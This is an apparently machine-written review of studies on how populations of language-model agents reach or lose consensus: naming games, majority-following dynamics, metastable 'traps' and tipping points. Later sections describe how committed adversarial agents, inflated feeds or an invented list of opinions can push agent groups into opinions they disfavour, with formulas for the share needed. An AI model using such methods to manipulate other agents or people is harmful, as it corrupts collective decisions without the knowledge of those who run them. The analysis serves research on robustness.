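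*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* describes the same contest in a simpler game without rewards, in which only the listener learns from each exchange. GPT-4o agents chose between the labels "Dog" and "Cat". In groups of 8 the winner varied from run to run, and in groups of 800 it was consistently "Cat". The paper also derives an approximate formula for the chance that a slightly favoured label wins:

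1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α.

Luck mostly determines which label wins when the number of agents, N, is well below α/(m|h|), where h is the speaker's bias, m is the number of labels in each message, and α measures how far a listener moves towards what it hears. If h is 0.01, α is 0.5 and each message has one label, this threshold is 50 agents. With these values, the favoured label wins about 73% of the time among 50 agents and more than 99.9% of the time among 500.

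The White/African results suggest that the influence of chance shrinks more slowly with population size in the matching game. Starting from the 72% at ten agents, the formula predicts more than 99.99% at 100. If the influence of chance instead shrinks with the square root of N, as it does when agents vote independently, the prediction is about 97%. The actual figure was 98.1%. This is only one word pair, and the formula was meant for a different game, but it would be unwise to extrapolate from a small test using the formula without checking it first.

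How fast the time to agreement grows with N also depends on the game. In Flint and colleagues' study, the most common time to consensus grew with the logarithm of N at intermediate sizes and then levelled off. In the game without rewards, it grew in proportion to N when measured in population rounds. In the classical game with an unlimited vocabulary, it grows with the square root of N. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, ran the classical game with live calls to three small models and had the listener decide whether to accept each word. They could cover only 50 to 150 agents, but even in that range the rate of growth changed with the temperature setting. Growth differs even among these naming games with language models, so there is probably no general rule for how long a population of agents takes to agree.

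### When outcomes become certain

Beyond some population size, every run that reached consensus ended on the strong word. For Llama with short/tall, two agents were enough. For QwQ-32B with Black/White, some runs still ended on the weak word in populations approaching 10,000. The other combinations fell between these two, so no single population size counts as "large" for all of them.

"Certain" here means the researchers saw no exceptions. Even if 1,000 runs all go the same way, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as about 0.3%. The thresholds are also specific to a fully mixed population whose agents start with empty memories.

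To explain the certainty, Flint and colleagues wrote down a mean-field equation for the game. Number the possible memories from 1 to 1,365 and let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term is negative because an agent with memory k gets a new memory when it plays. The double sum counts the agents whose memory becomes k. A randomly drawn agent has memory i with probability xᵢ, its partner has memory j with probability xⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent's memory then becomes k. One unit of time is the average wait between an agent's turns, or half a population round.

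Pₖ(i, j) follows from the table. If q(i) is the stored probability that an agent with memory i picks word A, then both agents pick A with probability q(i)q(j), and both pick B with probability (1 − q(i))(1 − q(j)). They disagree in two ways, with probabilities q(i)(1 − q(j)) and (1 − q(i))q(j). Each of these four outcomes leads to one particular new memory, so Pₖ(i, j) is zero for every other k.

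A fixed point is a set of shares that the equation leaves unchanged, which requires

xₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j) for every k.

Suppose that all agents have the same memory. Every game replaces the oldest interaction with a new one, so the memory stays the same only if it contains a single word ten times, five from the agent and five from its partners, and the agent is certain to pick that word again. This gives two fixed points, full consensus on A and full consensus on B. Mixed fixed points are possible in principle, but the researchers' numerical solutions almost always ended in one of the two consensus states.

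### Stable and unstable conventions

To see whether a consensus would last, the researchers calculated what happens when a few agents have stray memories of the other word. This disturbance changes roughly as e^(λt), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the linearised equations. The stray memories die out if λ is negative and multiply if it is positive.

When Llama agents chose between "straight" and "gay", Flint and colleagues found that λ, the growth rate of a small disturbance to a consensus, was 0.255 for "straight" and −0.060 for "gay". Each time the agents have a turn, a disturbance therefore grows by about 29% if the consensus is "straight" and shrinks by about 6% if it is "gay". A large population cannot stay on "straight", even though every agent would pick it first.

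This suggests that the reversal at six agents may depend partly on when the simulation stops. A pair of Llama agents counts as having agreed after six matches in a row. If both happen to start with "straight", the run ends with "straight" as the winner, but the pair might have switched given more time. The earlier Llama populations of 24 made a similar switch when they drifted from Q to M on their own. Running the small groups for thousands of rounds after their first agreement would show how much of the size effect remains.

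With GPT-4o and White/African, by contrast, both consensus states are stable, with a λ of −0.616 for "White" and −0.918 for "African". Each state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. Large populations always choose "African" because they start with every agent's memory empty, and that point lies in the basin of "African". A small population can stray into the other basin by chance. A population that already agreed on "White" would stay there unless something pushed it out. In the table of eigenvalues, both states are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations, including all those with GPT-4o and Phi-4.

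Tests with committed minorities broadly agree with this. In fully mixed populations of 10,000 GPT-4o agents, Passaro and colleagues found that the committed minority needed to overturn an established weak word was a median of 10.2% of the population, compared with 0.2% for Llama. However, two Llama results do not fit. Populations that started in full agreement on "her" or "short" abandoned those words without any committed agents, although the eigenvalues for both are negative. A likely reason is that the formula for converting scores into probabilities never gives exactly 100%. Agents with a perfect record on "her" will occasionally say "his", so the consensus is only approximately a fixed point and these deviations can undermine it.

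The equation also shows that testing a single agent can help predict what a group will do, since its only inputs are 1,365 measurements of one agent and the rule for pairing agents. Quadir's announcement warns that a model can seem aligned on its own and still produce outcomes that nobody chose, but it goes too far in claiming that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it".

### Populations that never agree

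Two word pairs with Llama, less/more and old/young, do not follow the trend towards certainty. Small populations agree on a word, but above a certain population size the share of runs that reach consensus falls, and large populations remain mixed.

With less/more, both consensus states are unstable. Whenever one word comes close to taking over, stray uses of the other multiply and move the population away from consensus. With old/young, one consensus state is unstable and the other is borderline, with λ almost exactly zero. Small groups probably still reach consensus by chance, since a short streak of matches is enough to end a run.

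Stopping after 1,000 population rounds might have cut off some very slow agreements. Passaro and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 rounds, and none of their fully mixed populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents reached consensus on either pair.

They also found that the mixed state depends on who meets whom. When each agent could play only the same four neighbours, every population agreed on either "old" or "young", at every size tested. When they kept four contacts per agent but reshuffled them before every interaction, agreement disappeared again. Repeated contact with the same neighbours therefore seems essential, perhaps because neighbours can settle on a word together before the rest of the population disturbs them. Networks did not produce agreement on less/more, except in about 10% of runs with four fixed neighbours and 1,000 agents.

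QwQ-32B with husband/wife shows the opposite pattern. Small populations failed to agree in a few runs, but large populations reliably settled on the strong word. One of the two consensus states is stable and the other is borderline. In a small group, chance can move the agents towards the borderline word, and they may stay near it without ever fully agreeing.

### How far the results reach

Flint and colleagues also found the growing certainty and the three kinds of mismatch with other memory lengths and temperatures, and when the reward for a match equalled the penalty for a mismatch. In a version where agents gave short reasons for their choices and remembered them, induction still occurred and became stronger with population size, but the researchers have yet to establish whether the same is true of reversal. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody has published the same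 measurements for current models.

Full mixing is probably the least realistic assumption, since most deployed agents will deal repeatedly with a limited set of others. In the network experiments of Passaro and colleagues, limiting who interacts with whom affected how quickly agents agreed more than which word won. Leaving aside the two Llama pairs that stay mixed, the same word won most runs on every type of network in 40 of 42 combinations. But with four neighbours each, QwQ-32B agents took about 12 times as long to agree on "he" or "she" as in a fully mixed population.

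Both exceptions involve GPT-4o. With full mixing, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. With four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. The result became more predictable as the population grew in both networks, but the winning word was different. The winner between "short" and "tall" also depended on the network. A tester who used large, fully mixed populations would therefore have been almost certain of the wrong word for deployments with fixed neighbours.

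A fully mixed simulation also cannot show whether it matters which agents are committed. On a network where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 2.6% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 34.9% when they held the least-connected positions.

Another gap is that every population in these studies consists of copies of one model, while real systems may combine several. GPT-4o populations settle on "his" and Phi-4 populations on "her", but we can't tell from these results what a population containing both would do. The same equation could be extended to two tables of probabilities, but the researchers have left this for future work.

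The stored probabilities are also specific to one prompt. With a different task, or with the words in a meaningful context, the same model might have other preferences, and the group might settle on another word. Flint and colleagues also use "misalignment" narrowly, to mean a difference between what agents prefer at the start and what the group adopts, not a departure from human values. When a Llama population settles on "gay", the word refers to nothing and helps or harms nobody. The outcome counts as misaligned only because a single Llama agent with no memory would pick a different word.

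## How large groups lose consensus when every agent sees all the others

An agent in the naming game knows only what happened in its own last few encounters. De Marzo and colleagues showed each of their agents the current choice of every other agent, and with most models, large groups had more trouble agreeing than small ones. They released the study in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it in August 2026.

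### Two letters and a list of friends

The agents choose between two opinions, k and z, and half the group starts with each. At every step, the software picks one agent at random and shows it a list of the others' opinions, each under a random name such as "X7v". The prompt calls the others the agent's friends and asks which opinion it wants to support. There is no right answer, no reward and no instruction to agree. The agent has no memory, and the list leaves out its own current opinion, so the agent cannot stick to an earlier choice out of consistency. In the main experiment, a run ends when everyone holds the same opinion or when each agent has had about ten turns.

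Language models favour "yes" over "no" so strongly that a group's choice between the two would mostly reflect that preference. The researchers instead labelled the two opinions k and z, between which the models have only a mild preference, and cancelled that preference by randomly swapping the labels between steps.

One study tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and ran 20 simulations with groups of 50 agents. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous every time, and Llama 3 70B agents did so in some runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never became unanimous, and their majorities stayed below 75%.

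### From one agent's response to a group's behaviour

To explain these differences, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the list it reads. For an average opinion m, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone holds the first opinion, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion is approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The fitted number β is the *majority force*. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option, whatever the list contains. If the group is split 60–40, m is 0.2, and an agent joins the majority 59.9% of the time when β is 1, 69% when β is 2, and 88% when β is 5.

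A majority grows only if the agents who update pick it more often than its current share. At β = 1, a 60% majority attracts 59.9% of the updates and slowly shrinks, while at β = 2 it attracts 69% and grows. In general, the average opinion changes over one population round at the rate

dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m.

When m is small, the right-hand side is close to (β − 1)m, so a small lead grows if β is above 1 and fades if β is below 1. Physicists use the same equation for the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. In that model, β is higher when the magnet is colder.

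Even above β = 1, the majority's lead stops growing before the group is unanimous. At β = 2 it levels off with about 98% of agents on one side. According to the curve, an agent facing a unanimous group still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), or 1.8% at β = 2, so a group of N agents has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. With 50 agents that is about one, and the group soon reaches a moment with none. With 1,000 it is about 20, and the chance that all of them join the majority at once is negligible.

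There is therefore a second threshold, β_t, above which ordinary chance fluctuations are large enough to make the group unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues estimate it as

β_t ≈ ½ ln N.

At the threshold value of β, N·e^(−2β) equals 1, so one dissenter remains on average. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

| What happens in the group | 50 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
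| No lasting majority forms | β below 1 | β below 1 |
| A stable majority forms, but some agents always dissent | β from 1 to 2.0 | β from 1 to 3.5 |
| The whole group soon agrees | β above 2.0 | β above 3.5 |

In this experiment, "consensus" means that all agents agree. A group of 1,000 agents with β = 3 does not reach consensus, although on average only two or three agents disagree with the rest.

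### The critical sizes

For most models, β fell as the group grew, while the threshold β_t rises with N. The two meet at the critical group size, N_c. Drawing on the journal version, Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that N_c was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested, though the researchers could afford only a few runs that big.

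An early version of the paper gave larger limits, about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o, because it used β = 1 as the cut-off. The two sets of figures describe different stages of the same decline. Groups of roughly 80 to 150 GPT-4o agents should still have a clear majority with a few dissenters, and only larger groups should lose that majority.

These sizes are rough estimates. At the threshold, N_c equals e^(2β), so an error of 0.35 in β doubles or halves the estimate. When De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the prompt on Llama 3 70B, the curve did not fit the responses to two of them at all, so the model's limit of 30 may not hold for another prompt. For opinions that mean something to the model, the curve also needs a term for the agents' own bias.

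The researchers also simulated groups in which agents who disagree can separate, as when some members of a travelling group go left and others go right. A group of 150 agents split into smaller groups, which then stayed together. *Network structures and collective behavior of AI agents*, Garcia's slides on the work, gives this as the reason for studying arbitrary choices, since it does not matter which way a group goes as long as it stays together. But the researchers supplied the rule that disagreement leads to separation. In the basic experiment, agents cannot leave, and a group that is too large stays divided.

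### Can the agents not count, or do they not try?

De Marzo and colleagues concluded that the social framing of the prompt was responsible for the falling majority force, and that poor counting alone could not explain it. They tested whether agents lose track of the majority in a long list by giving the same models plain sequences of up to 501 letters and asking which letter was more frequent. In the harder version, where each letter made up between 40% and 60% of the sequence, GPT-4o was right 79.5% of the time with 201 letters and 76% with 501. A β of 1, roughly its majority force in groups of 150, would imply only about 55% accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed no measurable majority force in groups of 50, was right 80% of the time on the longest sequences, more often than GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo.

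*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Itkin gave the original prompt to six models and fitted the majority force β for different group sizes. GPT-4o's β again fell as the list grew, but the decline disappeared when he added a sentence giving the number of supporters on each side. He infers that the limit comes from turning the list into a count.

The two sets of results are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its accuracy did not fall as the list got longer. GPT-4o can apparently identify the majority when asked to, and it follows the majority when told the numbers, but it seems not to work out the numbers reliably when the prompt asks only for its own opinion. The added sentence might also have worked by drawing attention to the majority, but Itkin did not test this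 separately. Either way, a designer could probably raise the critical size considerably by adding one line to the prompt.

### Newer models

All ten models in the original study date from 2023 or 2024. Itkin tested six models, including two from 2026 that reason before answering, Anthropic's Opus-4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Agents running on these two followed even slight majorities at every list length he tried, so he found no critical size for them. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, still showed the decline.

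The majority force β of DeepSeek's chat model stayed at about 1.9 however long the list was. Itkin counts this model as having no size limit either, because he uses the β = 1 cut-off. By the stricter threshold of ½ ln N, a constant β of 1.9 should stop producing unanimity above about 45 agents. But Itkin also reports that agents always joined a majority of 75%, whereas the curve predicts that they would join it 87% of the time at β = 1.9. The stricter threshold depends on rare dissent in nearly unanimous groups. If agents never dissent in such groups, unanimity can last at any size, and the limit of 45 is too low. Long runs with real DeepSeek agents would settle whether unanimity lasts in larger groups.

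Itkin's other figures are also a reason to be careful with exact sizes. He puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900 agents, six times the early estimate by De Marzo and colleagues, with both using the β = 1 cut-off. He says his method overestimates the majority force in small groups.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, majority force did not decline as groups grew for three newer models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. This could be due to changes to the prompt, which described the others as AI agents instead of friends and used opinions with real meanings. But Itkin kept the original prompt and found a similar difference between older and newer models, so the decline was probably mostly a weakness of older models.

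Newer agents can still struggle to agree in large groups. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents exchanged messages with the whole group and tried to settle on a number, with no stake in which number they chose. Agreement was unreliable even when no agent was trying to sabotage it, and it became less likely as the group grew. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions, and few involved agreement on a corrupted value. The task requires several rounds of negotiation, so an agent that can identify a majority perfectly may still fail at it.

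Adding more participants to a small majority may not have much effect. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), increasing the number of other participants from five to ten often made no significant difference to how much frontier models conformed, and in many cases they conformed more with five. Ten is too few to reveal a critical size, but the result counts against the idea that a larger majority always exerts more pressure.

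The comparison with magnets also works outside the original set-up. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, that discussed mathematics problems and political statements over a network. Each agent had its own persona and sent short written arguments to its contacts, some labelled friendly and others unfriendly. On questions it had not been fitted to, a more detailed magnet model, with a separate strength for each kind of tie, predicted opinion changes better than the standard alternatives. The fitted groups were on the ordered side of the transition, where agents build up conviction as they interact. However, nearly all the groups were the same size, so these runs cannot show whether the pull of the majority depends on N.

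### Why the naming game gives the opposite result

In the naming game of Flint and colleagues, larger populations settled more reliably on one particular word. This game differs from the majority-following game mainly in its prompt, which stays the same length however many agents there are, so an agent's response to a given memory cannot depend on population size. In the majority-following game, the list in the prompt grows with the population, and the older models respond differently to a longer list.

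The two experiments also measure different things. Flint and colleagues asked which word wins, and in large populations that depends on a slight bias in the agents' responses. De Marzo and colleagues removed any such bias by swapping the letters, so a group of any size is equally likely to settle on either opinion. In their experiment, group size affects whether the group settles at all.

The two games require different amounts of agreement for consensus. The naming game ends when 98% of recent interactions are matches, while the other game requires every agent to hold the same opinion. In a group of 1,000 agents with a constant majority force of 2.5, about seven would dissent at any time, and two agents drawn at random would match 98.6% of the time. The group would meet the naming game's criterion, but by the magnet equations it would typically need more than a hundred population rounds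 to reach unanimity, even briefly.

Some of the contrast would therefore remain even if the length of the list had no effect on the agents. To isolate that effect, an experimenter could show each agent a random sample of, say, 20 opinions at every population size.

### The comparison with Dunbar's number

De Marzo and colleagues compare their critical sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived it from how group size correlates with brain structure across primates. Estimates vary, and the researchers use about 200. A 2026 University of Konstanz press release issued through AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, goes further by giving AI its own Dunbar number of up to about 1,000 and concluding that language models are much more effective than people at reaching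 a shared solution.

This conclusion has little support, because no people played the game. Dunbar's number concerns keeping up relationships, which takes time and memory. These agents have no relationships and keep no memory between turns, and they only have to choose the more common of two letters. People given the same list, or better still a tally, might well do this in groups far larger than 200. In Centola and Baronchelli's experiment on how people form conventions, one group of 96 volunteers agreed on a name with much less information than these agents had. Two of the best-known models in the study, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, also had critical sizes well below Dunbar's number.

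De Marzo is more cautious than his university's press release. He told Dolan, in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". It involves no division of labour or reasoning about what others intend. He expects goals or rewards would make agreement easier, but this experiment had neither.

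### Do more capable models agree in larger groups?

The comparison with primates also rests on a claimed link between capability and group size. De Marzo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's majority force in groups of 50 and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding. They tested only ten models, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.25 to 0.94. The models also come from three developers, so they are not fully independent cases.

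The researchers argue that language understanding matters more than the amount of text a model can take in, because the correlation between that amount and critical size was only 0.49 and not statistically significant. Ten models are too few to show that this correlation differs from the one for language understanding. Critical size also increased with scores on five other measures of ability, including tests of mathematics and programming, so the data do not show that language understanding in particular is what matters.

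The evidence is even weaker for the claim that critical size grows exponentially with capability. In the early version of the paper, the curve was fitted to at most six models. The researchers left out GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were both far above the trend and for which they had only lower bounds on critical size. In his slides, Garcia asks whether there might be "two different scalings". The exponential growth also follows partly from the later definition of N_c. At the threshold, N_c equals e^(2β), so if β rises linearly with test scores, critical size rises exponentially.

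Comparisons within a model family are more informative, because the models share much of their training. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* compares a larger and a smaller model in each of three families, across up to 100 pairs of opinions. In every family, the larger model had the stronger majority force on most pairs, though the difference was pronounced only in the Qwen2.5 family. But a model's majority force in a small group is a poor guide to how large a group of its agents can agree. In Itkin's tests across families, GPT-4o had a majority force of about 7, against 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model, but GPT-4o's fell with group size and DeepSeek's did not.

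When a question has a right answer, greater capability can instead make models conform less. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models against a unanimous majority that gave a wrong answer. Larger models tended to conform less because they could solve more of the tasks, although the direct correlation between size and conformity was not statistically significant. Neither k nor z is a right answer, so an agent choosing between them has no such reason to resist the majority.

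## How conformity traps a population and a minority tips it

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, released in May 2026, De Marzo, Bellina, Castellano, Priesemann and Garcia gave agents a choice between opinions that models have preferences about, instead of the two meaningless letters used in De Marzo and colleagues' other study. They found that a group can get stuck on the opinion its members disfavour.

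The set-up was otherwise much the same. Agents had no memory and saw a list of what all the others supported. Groups usually had 50 agents. The researchers tested nine models with reasoning switched off or at its minimum, including Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They used 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, such as gun control against gun rights. Six were matters of taste, such as cats against dogs.

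The main example is a group of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", with 25 simulations from each of seven starting splits. From an even split, the group always moved to gender self-identification. When 35 agents started on biological sex classification, some groups moved to gender self-identification and others went the opposite way. When 45 started there, nearly all the groups stayed. When the same model chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups moved to renewable energy from every starting split. Llama 3.1 8B agents never got stuck on the gender question either.

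The researchers call the stuck groups misaligned only in a narrow sense: a group holds the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. A group that prefers cats but is stuck on dogs would count. The agents only name an opinion and never act on it. Dolan writes that such groups arise because early interactions create a false majority, but in the gender example the researchers set up a false majority at the start, and groups that began evenly split never got stuck.

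### How a group can override its members' preference

To describe these agents, the researchers added a bias term, h, to the response curve from the earlier study:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

As before, m is the average opinion and β is the majority force. A positive h means the agent prefers the first opinion. Because h is added to m, it has the same effect as a shift in the majority. An agent with h = 0.2 responds to an even split as an unbiased agent would to a 60–40 majority for the first opinion.

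In a group with β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent picks its favoured opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 5.7% of the time when 95% of them hold the disfavoured opinion. In the second case, 5% of the group already holds the favoured opinion, so updates at a rate of 5.7% barely increase its share, which stops growing at about 6%.

This group therefore has two stable states, one with about 99% of agents on the favoured opinion and one with about 94% on the disfavoured one. The starting split determines which one the group reaches. If more than about 71% of agents start on the disfavoured opinion, the group ends up in the second state. Every agent there would still lean towards the favoured opinion if the others were evenly split, but the agents never see an even split.

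### The boundary of the trap

The second state exists only if the bias is weak enough for the majority force to override it. The limit follows from the mean-field equation for a large group,

dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m,

in which the average opinion stops changing when m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Picture the two sides of that condition as a straight line and an S-shaped curve. With β above 1 and a weak bias, they cross three times. The outer crossings are the two stable states, and the middle one is the dividing point between them. A stronger bias towards the first opinion slides the curve to the left, which brings the two lower crossings together until they merge and disappear. At the moment they merge, the curve just touches the line, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve at a crossing is β(1 − m²), which gives

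m = −√(1 − 1/β).

The sign is negative because the disappearing state is the one on the disfavoured side. Rearranging the crossing condition gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Substituting the value of m gives the largest bias that still permits a trap:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β.

The paper's Methods section gives the same formula, as does *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (Ma, Sudakow and colleagues, 2025), which is about magnets rather than language models. A group can hold a disfavoured opinion for a long time if β is above 1 and the absolute value of h is below h_c. Physicists call this state *metastable*.

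The limit rises with the majority force β, from about 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3. At β = 2, agents can get stuck on one opinion even if they would choose the other up to 74% of the time when the population is evenly split.

### How many questions fall inside the boundary

The researchers fitted β and h for each combination of model and opinion pair. More than 60% of opinion pairs fell inside the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini). Smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, had fewer such pairs because their majority force was weaker.

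They then checked whether groups behaved as the fitted numbers implied. For each model they picked 20 opinion pairs at random and ran ten simulations of each, 1,800 in all, starting with about 95% of the agents on the disfavoured opinion. Groups inside the boundary tended to keep that opinion, while groups outside it moved to the favoured one. This is good evidence for the theory, because β and h describe how individual agents respond and the simulations tested groups.

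The percentages themselves mean less, because the researchers wrote the list of opinions and it contains near-duplicates, including two versions of the right to die and several questions about guns and abortion. Five different introductions to the prompt all produced the S-shaped curve, but β and h changed enough that a pair could be inside the boundary with one wording and outside it with another. Changing the temperature between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference.

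The researchers expect traps to become more common as models improve, because more capable models follow the majority more closely. Their comparisons within model families only weakly support this. In the two families where the larger model's majority force was only a little stronger, its biases were also slightly stronger, which makes traps less likely. Itkin found that two 2026 models followed even slight majorities, which suggests a high β, but he used neutral letters, so his tests did not measure how strong a preference such a majority could override.

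### Committed agents and what remains after they leave

A group that holds its favoured opinion needs a push to become trapped in the disfavoured one. The researchers added committed agents, which always gave the disfavoured opinion, to 50 ordinary Gemma 3 27B agents and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 committed agents moved the group to biological sex classification, and it stayed there after they were removed. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents moved the group only temporarily, and it went back to renewable energy once they were removed.

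The theory explains the difference. The energy question lies outside the boundary, so the group has only one stable state. Any number of committed agents can keep the group away from that state, but only while they are present. The 35 committed agents made up 41% of everyone present and the 225 made up 82%, so neither group was a small minority.

A group shows what physicists call *hysteresis* when its state depends on its past as well as its present conditions. To measure this, the researchers started with 30 committed agents on one side, reduced them to none, built up to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the sequence. With the same number of committed agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger before. The agents have no memory, but every prompt includes the others' current opinions, which preserve the effect of earlier pressure. The group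 also changed sides with at most 30 committed agents, so 35 were probably more than the gender question required.

The tipping point follows from the same equation with one change. Let z be the number of committed agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let s be +1 or −1 depending on which side they support. An ordinary agent now sees the average of both kinds,

M = (m + zs)/(1 + z),

and the ordinary agents' opinion settles where m = tanh[β(M + h)]. The old state disappears, again when two crossings merge, at

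z_c = β(1 − m²) − 1,

where m is the ordinary agents' average opinion at that moment.

For the group with β = 2 and h = 0.2, these equations give a z_c of about 0.40 for pushing the group into the trap, or 20 committed agents for 50 ordinary ones (28% of all agents). Getting it out takes a z_c of only about 0.04, or two committed agents for 50 ordinary ones. The effect of an attack on such a group would outlast the attackers, but a few agents committed to the other side could undo it. The asymmetry is greatest near the boundary and disappears when the agents have no bias.

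Across all the models, the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones. Averages over groups of similar predictions followed the theory closely, but individual pairs scattered more. The sweep may also have been too fast to give exact values, and a fast sweep makes a group look more resistant than it is. At each setting, the group had 50 steps to adjust. If a step is one agent's update, as it is elsewhere in the paper, each agent had about one turn, and a group close to its tipping point needs longer than that.

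### Does the majority force rise or fall with group size?

Nearly all the results so far come from groups of 50 agents. To test whether size matters, the researchers measured the response curve with lists for groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents, using three models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini) and three opinion pairs. As the list grew, the curve kept its shape, the majority force β stayed level or rose slightly, and the bias tended to shrink. A stronger majority force and a smaller bias both make a trap more likely, so the researchers conclude that larger groups are at least as susceptible as groups of 50.

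This test measured how single agents respond to longer lists. The researchers ran no populations larger than 50 ordinary agents, so the conclusion about large groups is a prediction from the fitted curves.

They suggest that a longer list of opinions dilutes the agent's own preference. But where both β and h changed, the agents may have kept their original preference and only become more responsive to the majority. From an even split, the chance that an agent picks its favourite depends on β multiplied by h, so it stays the same if β rises and h falls in proportion. For example, an agent with β = 2 and h = 0.2 and one with β = 2.5 and h = 0.16 both pick their favourite 69% of the time.

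This conflicts with the decline in β that De Marzo and colleagues found in most of their models. Dolan's account of the journal version, published three months after the newer study, repeats that finding. The two studies have no models in common and used different prompts, but both used a sampling temperature of 0.2, so temperature cannot explain the conflict.

The models' age is the most likely explanation, given Itkin's results with the original prompt, but his tests don't show whether meaningful opinions also matter. A small experiment could check this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini both prompts at the same five population sizes.

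Ma and colleagues calculate that, with a bias of 0.2, the second stable state, which traps a group in the opinion it doesn't favour, exists only if β is above 1.72. If β falls from 2 to 1.7 as the group grows, the trap disappears and the group returns to its favoured opinion. If β stays at 2, the trap remains and becomes harder to leave as the group grows.

### The same share means more agents

If β and h stay constant, so does the tipping point z_c, because the equations contain only shares and ratios. If it takes 20 committed agents to tip 50 ordinary ones, it takes 400 to tip 1,000 and 4,000 to tip 10,000. By this measure a larger population is harder to attack, because the attacker has to control more agents. The researchers write that fewer than 10% adversarial agents can sometimes tip "populations of 50 or more", but they tested the formula only with 50 ordinary agents.

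Small groups can also tip below the theoretical share, because chance may supply the last few converts. In the simpler model of Xie and colleagues, the expected wait below the tipping point grows roughly as

exp[(p_c − p)^1.65 × N],

where p is the committed share and p_c is the tipping point. A tester who measures tipping in a small group may therefore find a lower share than a large population would need.

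What the agents see matters more than how many committed agents exist. The researchers point out that a minority can look larger than it is by posting more often than everyone else, or with the help of a recommendation algorithm. In their experiments, every agent appeared exactly once on the list of opinions. On a platform where agents see a feed of 20 recent posts, an attacker would need a large share of the feed, which a few very active accounts might be able to fill however large the population was. An attacker could even show a single agent an entirely invented list of opinions.

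The pattern of contacts can also change the tipping share. In the naming game with 10,000 agents, Passaro and colleagues compared full mixing with networks in which each agent had four fixed neighbours, and placed the committed agents at random. For Phi-4, the median share needed to overturn a strong word fell from 28.8% with full mixing to 12.8% on networks. For Llama, it rose from 23.7% to 30.7%. Most of the models were easier to tip on a network, so an estimate from a fully mixed population may overstate the share needed to tip a networked one. These tests all used one population size, so, like the conformity experiments, they cannot show whether the tipping share changes with N.

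### Why traps last longer in larger groups

The mean-field equation ignores chance, so it predicts that a trapped group never escapes, but a finite group eventually does. In the group with β = 2 and h = 0.2, about 94% of agents hold the disfavoured opinion, and escape begins once chance has reduced that share to about 71%. This takes a net switch of about 11 agents in a group of 50 and about 111 in a group of 500. That many agents almost never switch together in the larger group, because the majority keeps pulling them back.

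Ma and colleagues show that the expected wait grows as e^(CN). To find C, they use a function that works like the height of a landscape,

U(m) = m·artanh(m) + ½ ln(1 − m²) − β(m²/2 + hm).

The stable states are valleys in this landscape, and the dividing point between them is the top of a hill. C is the increase in U from the valley where the group is trapped to the hilltop. At β = 2, C is about 0.039 for a bias of 0.2 and about 0.158 for a bias of 0.1.

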